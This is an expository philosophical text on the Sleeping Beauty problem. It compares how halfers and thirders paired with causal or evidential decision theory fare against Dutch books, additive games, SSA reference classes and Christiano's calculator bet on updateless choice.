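Briggs also proves that, under certain assumptions, nobody can make a Dutch book against a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. This converse result is needed because Dutch books against the other two pairings don't by themselves show that these two are any better, since somebody might find a book against them as well.

The proof requires rules that apply beyond Beauty's case. Briggs starts with an agent's credence in each possible world, leaving aside where she is in it. The agent conditionalizes this credence on whatever she learns about the world. Briggs's *Halfer Rule* leaves the result unchanged, while the *Thirder Rule* multiplies it by the number of places in that world where she might be, then rescales so that the credences sum to 1. The Halfer Rule is SSA with a minimal reference class, so Briggs's halfer is a double halfer, and the Thirder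 Rule is SIA.

An agent bets at *thirder odds* if she accepts exactly those bets for which

$$\sum_w P(w)\,N_w\,x_w > 0 ,$$

where $x_w$ is again what one acceptance adds in world $w$, and $P(w)$ is her credence in $w$ before any adjustment for the number of copies. The name is slightly misleading because it describes her bets and not her credences. As the derivation in the previous section showed, evidential halfers bet at thirder odds just as causal thirders do.

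To see why such a bettor is safe, imagine a second person who wakes exactly once in every world and whose credences are $P(w)$. Whenever the bookie offers Beauty a bet that pays $x_w$ at each of her $N_w$ wakings, he offers this second person a single bet that pays $N_w x_w$. She accepts if the sum above is positive, which is also when Beauty accepts. So the two of them take corresponding bets, and in every world they end up with the same amount of money. The second person never has to wonder how often she is betting, and she updates by conditionalization. Teller proved in 1973 that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person like that. If someone could make one against Beauty, the corresponding bets would be a book against the second person, which is impossible. (Briggs groups together worlds in which the bet pays the same amount and uses the expected number of copies in each group, but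 the idea is easier to see one world at a time.)

Hitchcock's waking bet would offer the second person a gain of $10 on Heads and a loss of $20 on Tails, so she would decline it. This also explains how a thirder can break the usual updating rule without being open to a Dutch book. Her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking, but if she is a causal decision theorist, she takes the same bets as somebody whose credence stayed at 1/2 and who bet once for the combined amount.

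Briggs states three assumptions about the agent and her bets, all of which came up in the previous section:

1. She is certain that, within any one world, she bets the same way at all the wakings she can't tell apart.
2. Accepting or refusing a bet gives her no evidence about what she is betting on.
3. Accepting a bet doesn't cause her to gain or lose anything except the stated payoff.

Briggs treats the third condition as part of what it means to bet, and sets aside cases that violate the second because they cause trouble for every Dutch book argument. The list leaves out the condition that an evidential halfer's choice must give her no information about what she does at wakings where she has different evidence. Conitzer uses this gap in his Dutch book against evidential agents.

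Within these limits, the result supports Briggs's conclusion that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Briggs also supports this with a separate argument about the accuracy of beliefs. Beauty therefore can't use a Dutch book of this kind to decide whether her credence in Heads should be 1/2 or 1/3 unless she already knows which decision theory is right. Other Dutch books may avoid this dependence. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, share the worry about Hitchcock's argument but construct another Dutch book for 1/3. Briggs explains that it works against halfers who follow Lewis and raise their credence in Heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday.

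### From bets to additive games

Beauty might have more options than accepting or refusing a bet, and she might wake with different evidence on different occasions. Conitzer proves in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a causal thirder always maximises her ex ante expected payoff in additive games, including games with these features.

He calls a game *additive* if Beauty's actions don't change how often she wakes or what she knows at any later waking, and if each choice adds its own amount to the total, as in the previous section. In such a game, the causal thirder only has to do what seems best to her at each waking.

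The proof sorts the wakings into *information sets*, which are groups of decision points that the player can't tell apart. Let $v$ be a waking, $w_v$ the world it belongs to, and $\pi_v(a)$ what action $a$ contributes to the total payoff at that waking. The second condition guarantees that we can split up the total in this way. If Beauty takes action $a_I$ whenever she is in information set $I$, the ex ante value of her plan is, apart from a constant,

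$$\sum_I \sum_{v \in I} P(w_v)\,\pi_v(a_I) .$$

Her choice in one information set has no effect on the terms for the others, so the best plan maximises each inner sum separately. Now suppose that she wakes in $I$ and is a thirder. Her credence in each waking $v$ in $I$ is $P(w_v)/Z_I$, where $Z_I$ is a number that makes the credences add up to 1. As a causal decision theorist, she therefore maximises

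$$\frac{1}{Z_I}\sum_{v \in I} P(w_v)\,\pi_v(a) .$$

This is the same inner sum divided by a number she can't affect, so the same action is best.

A halfer divides her credence in a world among all its wakings in $I$, so if there are several, each gets less weight than it has in the ex ante sum. Conitzer shows how this can lower her expected payoff, using a game in which Beauty presses Left or Right at every waking. Left pays 3 if the coin landed Heads, Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed Tails, and any other press pays nothing. The causal halfer expects 3/2 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. But always pressing Right is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 2$ per run, compared with 3/2 for always pressing Left.

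An evidential thirder happens to choose correctly in this game. But suppose Left pays 5 after Heads instead of 3. Always pressing Left is then worth 5/2, and always pressing Right is still worth 2. She values Left at 5/3 and Right at $\tfrac23 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = \tfrac83$, so she wrongly presses Right. More generally, let Left pay $h$ after Heads. Always pressing Left is better if $h$ is above 4, and the causal thirder and the evidential halfer both switch to Left at that point. The causal halfer switches too early, at 2, and the evidential thirder switches too late, at 8.

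The theorem also gives a quick proof that causal thirders are safe from Dutch books under certain assumptions. Beauty must know from the start which bets she will get and not forget this, her bets must not affect her later wakings or one another, and the bookie must offer the same bet at wakings she can't tell apart. The bets then form an additive game, with the Sunday bet as an extra first round. Since Beauty maximises her ex ante payoff and could break even by refusing every bet, she can't end up with a plan that is certain to lose money.

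Conitzer thinks this counts somewhat in favour of being a thirder but doesn't settle the matter. A halfer could reply that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best according to her current beliefs, even if another choice would have maximised her expected payoff from the start. He suspects a committed halfer would rather accept this mismatch than give up the philosophical views that led her to 1/2. The halfer could also adopt some version of EDT.

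### Can it be rational to accept a sure loss?

Schwarz defends the causal halfer in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. He agrees that a bookie can guarantee that she loses money, but denies that this makes her irrational.

He begins with a game in which you and another person each get a box. A coin toss decides whether the boxes contain $60 each or are both empty. If you open yours, you keep any money inside, but you pay $40 if it is empty. You also pay $40 if the other person opens an empty box. You don't care about the other person's money. Whatever she does, opening your box leaves you $10 better off on average than leaving it shut. But if you both open your boxes, you lose an average of $10, and if neither of you does, you lose nothing.

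If the other person is your clone, you are in the same position as the duplicate prisoners. You should keep your box shut under EDT and open it under CDT. Schwarz thinks CDT is right.

Beauty faces the same payoffs with Schwarz's ticket from the previous section, which costs $40 at each waking and pays $100 on Heads. The other waking takes the place of the clone. To turn the average loss into a sure one, Schwarz has the bookie first sell her a bet for $65 that pays $140 on Tails. For a halfer who has already bought that bet, the expected totals in dollars are:

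| | She buys at the other waking | She refuses at the other waking |
|---|---|---|
| She buys now | $-5$ | $15$ |
| She refuses now | $-15$ | $5$ |

(Heads has no other waking, so for Heads the columns describe what she would have done if there had been one.) If she buys whenever she can, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. As a causal halfer, she can be confident that she buys at the other waking, so the left-hand column applies. In that column, refusing now would increase her expected loss.

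This is why Schwarz calls the situation a Newcomb problem. In the game with two people, causal players do badly because they are playing against other causal players, just as causal theorists in Newcomb's problem do badly because their closed box is empty. A causal player who faced an evidential player would make $15 on average. A Dutch book is supposed to reveal a conflict among the agent's own attitudes, and Schwarz sees none here. If Beauty could arrange to refuse at both wakings, she should, but she can control only what she does now.

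In the comments under Schwarz's post, a reader objected that Beauty loses money by buying these tickets and asked how a rational person could accept that. Schwarz replied that if refusing were rational, and Beauty knew she was rational, she could be sure that she refuses at the other waking. Buying now would then win $60 on Heads and lose only $40 on Tails, so it would be better than refusing. The reader then agreed that CDT recommends buying, but still didn't accept CDT.

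That answer shows that a causal halfer can't consistently think it best to refuse. It won't persuade anybody who rejects CDT, and even a causal halfer has reason to regret her position in advance. On Sunday she would pay up to $10 to have the researchers stop her from buying the tickets, because buying at every waking costs her an average of $10 and her Sunday decision could prevent both purchases. After waking, she would see nothing wrong with buying. A causal theorist has to accept a similar change of preference in Newcomb's problem, where she would commit to taking one box before the demon predicts her choice, but would prefer to take both boxes afterwards. If she is comfortable with that, she can also accept the sure loss in Beauty's case, and needn't become a thirder to avoid it.

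Schwarz limits his defence to halfers, and it wouldn't help the evidential thirder in Briggs's Dutch book. Suppose she accepts Briggs's waking bet whenever she gets it. By her own credences, refusing just once, with the other waking unchanged, would save her $20 with probability 1/3 and cost her $5 with probability 2/3, an expected gain of about $3.33. So she can't say, as the causal halfer can, that refusing now would have made things worse.

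## Which version of SSA does the agreement need?

So far, the evidential halfer has used a minimal reference class, and her choice has been evidence only about what her copies do. The definitions of SSA and EDT don't require either restriction. Lewis includes more than the agent's copies in the reference class, and an agent's choice can also be evidence about people whose situation differs slightly from hers.

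### A general condition

Let $D_w$ be the number of *correlated deciders* in world $w$, which includes the agent and everyone else whose choice she believes her own choice reveals. Each faces the same bet, and each acceptance adds $x_w$ to the total. As before, $N_w$ is the number of the agent's copies in $w$, and $R_w$ is the size of her reference class in $w$.

SSA gives $w$ a weight of $P(w)N_w/R_w$. If an evidential agent accepts the bet, she expects $D_w$ acceptances that she wouldn't expect if she refused it. Her expected gain from accepting is therefore proportional to

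$$\sum_w P(w)\,\frac{N_w}{R_w}\,D_w\,x_w \;=\; \sum_w P(w)\,N_w\,x_w\cdot\frac{D_w}{R_w}.$$

The expected gain for an agent who uses CDT with SIA is still proportional to $\sum_w P(w)N_w x_w$. The two sums differ only by the factor $D_w/R_w$. If this ratio is the same in every world the agent still thinks possible, it factors out of the sum and the two agents agree about every additive bet.

If $D_w/R_w$ isn't the same in every world, the two agents disagree about some bet. Suppose the ratio is larger in world $u$ than in world $v$, and a bet gains $1/(P(u)N_u)$ per acceptance in $u$, loses $t/(P(v)N_v)$ per acceptance in $v$, and pays nothing in other worlds. The causal agent's sum is $1-t$, and the evidential agent's is $D_u/R_u - t\,D_v/R_v$. If $t$ is slightly above 1, the causal agent refuses and the evidential agent accepts. So the two pairings agree on all additive bets exactly when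 $D_w/R_w$ is constant.

In the original derivation, $D_w$, $R_w$ and $N_w$ were all equal, so the ratio was 1. Conitzer puts this special case in words: the evidential halfer bets like the causal thirder if the wakings that are "like" the present one, in the sense that Beauty chooses alike at them, are also the ones she can't distinguish from it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives much the same condition: others must be in my exact epistemic situation if and only if they act as I do. (It adds that I must care about their payoffs as much as my own.)

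The reference class can also include people who aren't the agent's copies without breaking the agreement, if they are all correlated deciders or if the class is, say, ten times as large as the number of correlated deciders in every world. The ratio also applies to the imperfectly matched wakings from the derivation if we let $D_w$ be the expected number of extra acceptances. When the other waking matches Beauty's choice with probability 0.8, $D_w$ is 1.6 and $R_w$ is 2 after Tails, so the ratio is 0.8, compared with 1 after Heads. This is why her limit for the coupon fell from 67p to 62p.

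### Lewis's halfer on Monday

Lewis's halfer includes every waking in the experiment in her reference class. Before she learns what day it is, these wakings are all her copies, so if she follows EDT, she still bets like the causal thirder.

Now somebody tells her that it is Monday and offers her a bet available only after this announcement. She is the only decider in each world, so $D_w = 1$ in both. Her reference class still has two members after Tails, so the ratio of deciders to members is 1 for Heads and 1/2 for Tails. She therefore gives Tails half the weight that the causal thirder gives it.

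Draper and Pust built their Dutch book on this difference. It consists of one bet on Sunday and one on Monday, after the announcement. Some round numbers show how it works. On Sunday, Beauty pays \$15 for a ticket that pays \$30 on Tails. On Monday, when her credence in Heads has risen to 2/3, she pays \$20 for a ticket that pays \$30 on Heads. After Heads she loses \$15 and gains \$10, and after Tails she gains \$15 and loses \$20, so she is \$5 poorer either way. (The bookie can again make each price a few cents better than fair.)

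EDT protected her against Hitchcock's bets, but it doesn't protect her here, because she buys a single Monday ticket in either case and has no second purchase to take into account. She also can't object that the bookie knows more than she does, since she knows what day it is.

A double halfer still gives Heads 1/2 after the announcement, so the Monday ticket is worth only \$15 to her and she refuses to pay \$20. The thirder, whose credence in Heads has risen to 1/2, refuses for the same reason. Since both avoid the Dutch book, it is an argument against the wide reference class and doesn't settle whether Beauty should give Heads 1/2 or 1/3 when she first wakes.

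Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) relates the case to the Reflection Principle, which says that if you are certain you will have some credence tomorrow, you should have it today. Lewis's halfer knows on Sunday that her credence in Heads will be 2/3 on Monday however the coin lands, yet her credence on Sunday is 1/2. Thirders also seem to break the principle when they go from 1/2 to 1/3 on waking. Conitzer thinks Lewis's halfer breaks it more seriously, because she knows what day it is when she adopts the new credence.

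### Two coins

Conitzer's example in that article counts against halfers using the minimal class, although the Draper-Pust book might suggest that they should. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday, then show her the result of the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell which coin she is looking at. If she sees Heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

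After seeing one of two fair coins land Heads, her credence that the coins match should surely be 1/2, since one coin's result is no evidence about whether it matches the other. But a double halfer, who uses the minimal reference class, rules out only the world where both coins landed Tails. The other three worlds stay equally likely, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence that they match is 1/3. It would also have been 1/3 if she had seen Tails. When the researchers then tell her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2. She knew beforehand that this would happen, and she doesn't sleep or lose any memories in between.

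If her reference class includes all the wakings, she gets the natural answer. If both coins landed Heads, she is certain to see Heads at a random waking. If only one did, the chance is 1/2. Two worlds have exactly one Heads, so together they have the same weight as the world with two.

Now suppose that at both wakings she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coins landed alike. If she always buys, she has two tickets whatever happens, so on Sunday she would set her limit at 50p. A causal thirder also stops at 50p, because two wakings with Heads belong to the world where the coins match and two belong to the worlds where they differ. The evidential agent's limit depends both on her reference class and on what she learns from her choice:

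| Reference class | Her choice reveals only what she does when she sees the same result | Her choice reveals what she does on both days |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 50p | 33p |
| All wakings | 67p | 50p |

In the left-hand column, the correlated deciders are her copies, so she needs the minimal reference class. In the right-hand column, every world contains two correlated deciders, so she needs the class of all wakings. An agent can therefore bet correctly with the odd credence of 1/3 and badly with the sensible credence of 1/2.

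The right-hand column seems more realistic. The ticket depends only on whether the coins match, and it is hard to see why Beauty would buy it on seeing Heads but not on seeing Tails. But in that case she needs the same wide reference class that caused problems for Lewis's halfer on Monday.

### A coin with three sides

The rule "use the wide class except in cases like Lewis's" also fails for an evidential agent, as a game in a footnote to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows. The researchers toss a fair three-sided coin, which can land Heads, Tails or Edge. Beauty may wake with either of two kinds of information, which we can picture as a red room and a blue room. At each waking she presses Left or Right.

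| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakings | red | blue | red and blue |
| Left pays, per waking | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Right pays, per waking | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Always pressing Left is worth $\tfrac23\cdot 3 = 2$ per run, and always pressing Right is worth $\tfrac13\cdot 2\cdot 2 = \tfrac43$, so Left is better.

Suppose she wakes in the red room, which rules out Tails. With the minimal class, she gives Heads and Edge 1/2 each. A causal agent with these credences expects 3/2 from Left and 1 from Right, and presses Left. An evidential agent reasons that the rooms are symmetrical, so she would press the same button in the blue room. She still expects 3/2 from Left, but expects $\tfrac12\cdot(2+2) = 2$ from Right. She presses Right in both rooms and earns an average of 4/3 instead of 2.

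An evidential thirder makes the same mistake. There is one red waking after Heads and one after Edge, so SIA gives the same credences as SSA with the minimal class.

The wide reference class corrects the error. It has one member after Heads and two after Edge, so in the red room Beauty gives Heads a credence of 2/3. She expects 2 from Left and 4/3 from Right, so she presses Left.

Conitzer then adds one waking each after Heads and Tails, but none after Edge. At these wakings Beauty has a third kind of information (say, a green room) and nothing to press, so they don't affect the money and Left is still the better policy. But every world now contains two wakings, so in the red room the wide class again gives Heads and Edge 1/2 each.

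| Reference class | $D_w/R_w$ after Heads | $D_w/R_w$ after Edge | Evidential agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 2 | Right |
| All wakings | 1 | 1 | Left |
| All wakings, with the green room added | 1/2 | 1 | Right |

She could press Left again if she left the green room out of her reference class, keeping only the wakings at which she has something to decide, but her credences would then depend on where she has buttons. If the researchers let her press a button only in the red room, there is one decider after Heads and one after Edge, so she needs to give Heads a credence of 1/2 in the red room. When she had buttons in both rooms, she needed to give it 2/3. Only the buttons differ between the two cases, while the coin, the wakings and her evidence about how the coin landed are the same. In his paper on Dutch books, Conitzer objects to a similar choice of reference class because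 he finds it hard to accept that credences should depend on the details of the bets.

If an evidential agent's choices are evidence about people with different information, no version of SSA with a reference class fixed independently of the bets will always make her agree with the causal thirder. She would have to choose her reference class separately for each decision, so that its size is proportional to the number of correlated deciders.

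### Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential agents

In the game with the three-sided coin, the evidential agent earns less than she could. Conitzer's Dutch book makes her lose money for certain.

Beauty wakes on both days, and the only thing that can differ between wakings is the colour of the room. The researchers toss two fair coins. Coin one determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Coin two determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or has the opposite colour to Monday's. This gives four equally likely worlds:

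| Coin one, coin two | White, Grey | White, Opposite | Black, Opposite | Black, Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |

When Beauty wakes in a white room, three worlds remain possible, and each contains exactly one white room. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each world should get a credence of 1/3, so the probability that coin two landed Opposite is 2/3.

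On Sunday, the bookie offers Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if coin two lands Grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookie offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if coin two landed Opposite. She gets no offer in a grey room.

| | Coin two lands Grey | Coin two lands Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 22 | −20 |
| Bet in the white or black room | −24 | 9 |
| Bet in the room of the other colour | no offer | 9 |
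| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everybody accepts the Sunday bet, which is worth 1 on average. In the white room, a causal agent expects $\tfrac23\cdot 9 - \tfrac13\cdot 24 = -2$ from the second bet and refuses it. An evidential agent considers what she would do in a black room. The bet is equally good or bad there, so if she accepts it now, she concludes that she accepts it there too. She expects $\tfrac23\cdot 18 - \tfrac13\cdot 24 = 4$ and accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, so she always loses 2 overall.

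For an agent planning on Sunday, accepting the second bet whenever it comes up has an expected value of $\tfrac12\cdot 18 - \tfrac12\cdot 24 = -3$. It looks much better from the white room because of what Conitzer calls a selection bias. Three of the four worlds contain a black room, and the bet made in that room wins in two of them and loses in the third, where coin one landed Black and coin two Grey. Seeing a white wall rules out only this third world, so when Beauty counts her bets in black rooms, she includes both gains and leaves out the loss. A causal agent avoids this bias because she doesn't count the bets in black rooms.

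A wider reference class doesn't help. Every world has two wakings, so $R_w$ is 2 everywhere if she includes them all. If she includes only her copies, $R_w$ is 1 in all the remaining worlds. The number of correlated deciders is 1 if coin two landed Grey and 2 if it landed Opposite, so the ratio varies between worlds with either class.

The grey room prevents a dispute about credences. Conitzer regards his case as essentially the same as *Technicolor Beauty*, a variant that Titelbaum introduced in 2008. In that variant, Beauty goes through the ordinary experiment, but when she wakes she sees a piece of paper, which is red on one day and blue on the other. A second coin toss determines the order. If she sees red and uses the minimal reference class, her credence in Heads drops to 1/3, although the colour has nothing to do with how the first coin landed. Briggs counts this instability against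 the Halfer Rule. Halfers who use a wide reference class can keep the credence at 1/2, so not all halfers would accept the same bets. If Beauty wakes in a grey room instead of sleeping through Tuesday, both kinds of halfer have the same credences.

Technicolor Beauty also shows that a small change can make the two pairings disagree. Suppose Beauty is an evidential agent who uses the minimal reference class, and the researchers offer her the coupon that pays £1 on Tails. Without the coloured paper, she will pay at most 67p, the same as the causal thirder. With it, she gives Tails a probability of 2/3 and still counts two purchases after Tails, because she has no reason to think she would buy on seeing red but not on seeing blue. She will then pay up to 80p, the same as an agent who uses EDT with SIA.

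The bookie doesn't need memory loss either. In another version, Conitzer replaces the white and black wakings with two people, White and Black, who are psychological twins. The researchers wake only White with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both at once in separate rooms with probability 1/2. The twins can't communicate, and both want to maximise the balance of a joint account. If they are evidential agents, each accepts the second bet for the same reasons as before, and the account always loses 2.

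In the prisoner's dilemma, two rational people can reach an outcome they both dislike, but they have different aims. White and Black have the same aim, so their sure loss can't be excused in that way. Conitzer still admits that a sure loss shared between two people is less clearly a sign of irrationality than one a single person brings on herself.

### How an evidential agent could reply

She could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she does in a black one. The number of correlated deciders would then equal the number of her copies. With the minimal class, she would agree with the causal thirder again. In the white room she would treat her black-room choice as fixed, expect to lose 2 by accepting the bet, and refuse it. Conitzer accepts that this blocks his Dutch book. He also accepts that Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are safe could then be extended to Beauties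 who wake with different information.

But Conitzer doesn't think she can always deny it. She might have good reason to if, for instance, a brain scan had shown that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and in black rooms. But the scan might instead show that the colour has no influence on her decisions, and the bookie needs only one such case. Even without a scan, Conitzer thinks she should expect to make the same choice in both colours of room. Similarly, if we see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides.

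Beauty also doesn't need to be certain of what she would do in the other room. Conitzer notes that the Dutch book still works if she is only 99% confident. In fact, if her choice in the other room matches her current choice with probability $r$, whichever choice she makes now, she values the second bet at $12r - 8$, so she accepts it whenever $r$ is above 2/3.

Some game theorists get the same result by definition. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies agents who combine EDT with a generalised form of double halving. When such an agent considers changing her plan, she assumes that she makes the change throughout her current information set and keeps to the plan everywhere else. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) similarly assumes that an evidential agent decides only for her current information set, and a causal agent only for her current decision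 point.

This rule is clear, and with it the agreement holds for additive payoffs. But it specifies which choices the agent may treat as changing with her own without showing that her other choices are uncorrelated with the present one. An evidential agent counts her copies' choices because her own choice is evidence of theirs. If her choice is equally good evidence of what she does in a black room, she needs a further reason to leave the black room out.

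Conitzer's argument concerns correlations between one decision and other, similar decisions. He mentions that an evidential theorist might also respond by ignoring these and counting only correlations with something in the environment, such as a demon's prediction or a brain lesion. He isn't sure that anyone can make this distinction coherently. A halfer who ignored the evidence her choice gives about her choices at other wakings would bet like a causal halfer, and so be open to Hitchcock's Dutch book again.

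Or she could choose updatelessly, by picking the policy that is best by the prior probabilities, without updating on the colour of the room. She would then give full weight to the world that a white wall rules out, see that accepting the second bet loses 3 on average, and refuse it. This works whether or not her choices in the two rooms are correlated. But SSA then plays no part in her decision, since she would choose the same policy whatever credences she had on waking.

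## Why does an evidential agent who updates count evidence twice?

An evidential thirder will pay up to 80p for a coupon that Beauty, planning on Sunday, would buy only below 67p, and she falls for Briggs's Dutch book. Both results have the same cause. SIA multiplies the weight of each world by $N_w$, and EDT multiplies the payoff there by $N_w$ again, so she accepts a bet when

$$\sum_w P(w)\,N_w^2\,x_w > 0 ,$$

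although the ex ante sum contains $N_w$ only once.

In the game where Left pays 5 after Heads and Right pays 2 at each waking after Tails, the evidential thirder wrongly presses Right, because she values it at $\tfrac23\cdot 2\cdot 2 = \tfrac83$ and Left at only $\tfrac53$. As a footnote in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* explains, the number of Tails wakings occurs twice in the product for Right. It raises her credence in Tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and it is also the first 2 after that credence. The second 2 is the payoff. She would press Left if she counted the wakings only once, either in her credence (5/3 for Left against 4/3 for Right) or in the payoffs (5/2 against 2).

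Double-counting can also happen without memory loss, even when every world contains the same number of people. It only requires that more people have the evidence in some worlds than in others, which is true of most evidence.

### The calculator bet

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats an example from the researcher Paul Christiano as one of the two main objections to the view it defends. Somebody offers you a bet on a mathematical statement X, which you think is as likely to be true as false. A calculator that is 99% reliable then displays "true". At what odds should you bet?

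Christiano thinks the answer is clearly 99%, which means risking up to \$99 to win \$1. But an evidential agent will accept much worse terms if four assumptions hold:

1. She cares about the total that she and her copies win, and not about which of them wins it.
2. The universe is so large that some large number $N$ of people just like her have such a calculator and can bet on X.
3. She treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty. X is either true for all these people or false for all of them.
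4. She first updates on what her calculator displays, then chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it.

Her copies are the people whose calculators display "true". There are $0.99N$ of them if X is true and $0.01N$ if it is false. Suppose the bet wins \$1 if X is true and loses \$1,000 if it is false. For one person with a credence of 99% in X, the bet is worth $0.99 - 0.01\cdot 1000$, a loss of about \$9. The evidential agent instead expects, in dollars,

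$$0.99\cdot 0.99N \;-\; 0.01\cdot 0.01N\cdot 1000 \;\approx\; 0.88N ,$$

so she accepts. She would risk up to $0.99^2/0.01^2 = 9801$ dollars to win one, which are the odds of somebody who is 99.99% sure of X.

If these people had agreed in advance to accept the \$1,000 bet whenever their calculators displayed "true", they could have expected to lose a total of $\tfrac12\cdot 0.01N\cdot 1000 - \tfrac12\cdot 0.99N$ dollars, or about \$4.50 per person.

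The agent bets as if two independent calculators had both displayed "true", however reliable the calculator is. If it is right 60% of the time, she bets at 69%, and if it is right 90% of the time, she bets at almost 99%.

The third assumption matters because the agent counts evidence twice only if the bet is about something that is the same for all her copies. Suppose instead that each person's calculator reports on a separate coin. In a very large universe, about half the coins land Heads, and about 99% of the people who read "Heads" are right. The agent already knows roughly how much her copies would win in total and learns almost nothing more about it from her own reading, so she bets at 99%.

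Several pairings are compared below, using the largest loss that each agent will risk to win \$1:

| Pairing | Credence in X | Acceptances she counts if X is true, and if it is false | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 99% | 1 and 1 | \$99 |
| EDT with SSA, minimal class | 50% | $0.99N$ and $0.01N$ | \$99 |
| EDT with SIA | 99% | $0.99N$ and $0.01N$ | \$9,801 |
| EDT with SSA, class of all $N$ people | 99% | $0.99N$ and $0.01N$ | \$9,801 |
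| CDT with SSA, minimal class | 50% | 1 and 1 | \$1 |

The first two agents agree again, both betting at 99%. With the wide reference class, SSA gives the same credence as SIA, because the class has $N$ members whether or not X is true. The evidential agent then overbets, just as she does with SIA. The ratio of correlated deciders to members of the class is 0.99 if X is true and 0.01 if it is false, so the condition for agreement is not met.

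An agent who uses SSA with the minimal class stays at 50% credence in X after her calculator shows "true", because some people see "true" whether X is true or false, so she can't exclude either possibility. This is a strange credence to have when the calculator is right 99 times in 100. She still bets sensibly if she follows EDT, but if she follows CDT, the calculator doesn't change her bets either.

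### Choosing without updating

Christiano concludes that an evidential agent shouldn't update before she calculates expected values. She should be updateless and choose the policy that is best by the prior probabilities. In the calculator case, she compares the worlds where X is true and where it is false at their original 50%, and counts the people in each who would be following her policy. A bet that wins \$1 or loses $L$ dollars is then worth

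$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.99N \;-\; \tfrac12\cdot 0.01N\cdot L ,$$

which is positive when $L$ is below 99.

She still takes her calculator into account. If it had displayed "false", there would have been $0.01N$ people like her in the worlds where X is true and $0.99N$ in those where it is false, and she would have risked only about a cent to win a dollar. The numbers of copies already reflect the evidence from the calculator, so if she also updates on it, she counts it twice.

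Christiano thinks that the usual arguments for updating don't count against this. People defend updating by counting the observers who would have made a given observation or by making Dutch book arguments, and he takes both to be about how an agent should bet. An updateless agent bets at 99% after seeing "true", as she should according to these arguments. If we define her beliefs as the odds at which she bets, they are a result of the evidential calculation rather than an input to it. Other principles, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, can still guide her choice of prior.

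SSA with the minimal reference class comes very close to not updating, because it only excludes worlds in which nobody has the agent's evidence. In a large universe where calculators and eyes make random errors, for each possible piece of evidence, every world contains somebody who has it, so minimal SSA excludes none of them. An evidential agent who uses minimal SSA in such a universe is therefore updateless, even if it doesn't intend to be.

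In a small world, an evidential agent who updates may exclude some possible worlds. Usually this doesn't matter, because her choice makes no difference in the worlds she excludes, but it can matter if somebody has predicted her choice. Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the demon puts the million pounds in the first box only if she predicts that you would take only that box if you saw it full. The demon's predictions are 99% reliable. You see a million pounds in the first box and a thousand in the second.

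If you see that the first box is full and you are the only person in this position, minimal SSA excludes all the worlds where it is empty, because nobody in them sees what you see. You are now certain of the million, so you take both boxes and get a thousand more. But people who would take both boxes find the first one full only 1% of the time. They average about £11,000, while people who would take only the first box average about £990,000, assuming everyone who finds it empty takes the thousand. An updateless agent therefore takes one box. In a large universe where many copies of you face the demon, some of them see a full box whatever they are inclined to do, so minimal SSA excludes no worlds. If you care about the total your copies receive, you take one box too.

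This makes it hard to see what SSA contributes to the pairing. Minimal SSA changes the agent's actions only when it excludes a world where her choice has an effect, and then it can leave her with a worse policy. One could change the rule so that she excludes only worlds where her present decision has no effects. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research, accepts that this version would still work, but objects that it serves no purpose in making decisions and isn't philosophically appealing to him. He considers Conitzer's Dutch book an even stronger argument against EDT with SSA, and takes it to show that evidential agents shouldn't update on empirical evidence at all.

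Finnveden leaves open whether the same goes for learning mathematics. There is a case which suggests that it does. Suppose you think two statements, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, are independent and each 50% likely to be true. Half of your $N$ copies try to prove the first and half try to prove the second, and everyone who tries to prove a true statement succeeds. You have just proved $Y_1$. Somebody offers you a bet that both statements are true, which now seems 50% likely. If both are true, all $N$ people have a proof and get the same offer. If only $Y_1$ is true, half of them do. So if you take your choice as evidence about everyone who has found a proof, you think twice as many people win as lose, and you will risk up to \$2 to win \$1. With a \$2 stake, the policy loses an average of 25 cents per person:

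$$\tfrac14\cdot N\cdot 1 \;-\; \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{N}{2}\cdot 2 \;=\; -\tfrac{N}{4} .$$

This example has nearly the same structure as Conitzer's case of the twins White and Black, with proofs in place of coloured rooms. As there, minimal SSA doesn't help, and you can avoid the loss by denying that your choice is evidence about people who proved the other statement. So it is a weaker argument against updating than the calculator bet, which only requires your choice to be correlated with the choices of people who saw the same display.

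### Should the agent take the bet anyway?

Some people think the evidential agent is right to accept the \$1,000 bet. Only the people who see "true" bet along with you, and if X is true, every one of them wins. Since you are 99% sure that X is true, you are 99% sure that you are choosing for a group with no losers. The terms would be terrible if your choice instead settled whether all $N$ people bet on whatever their own calculators display, because there would be $0.99N$ winners and $0.01N$ losers whether X is true or false. The number of people who bet with you is a real consequence of your choice, so on this view you should count it, even though you have already used the calculator to form your credence.

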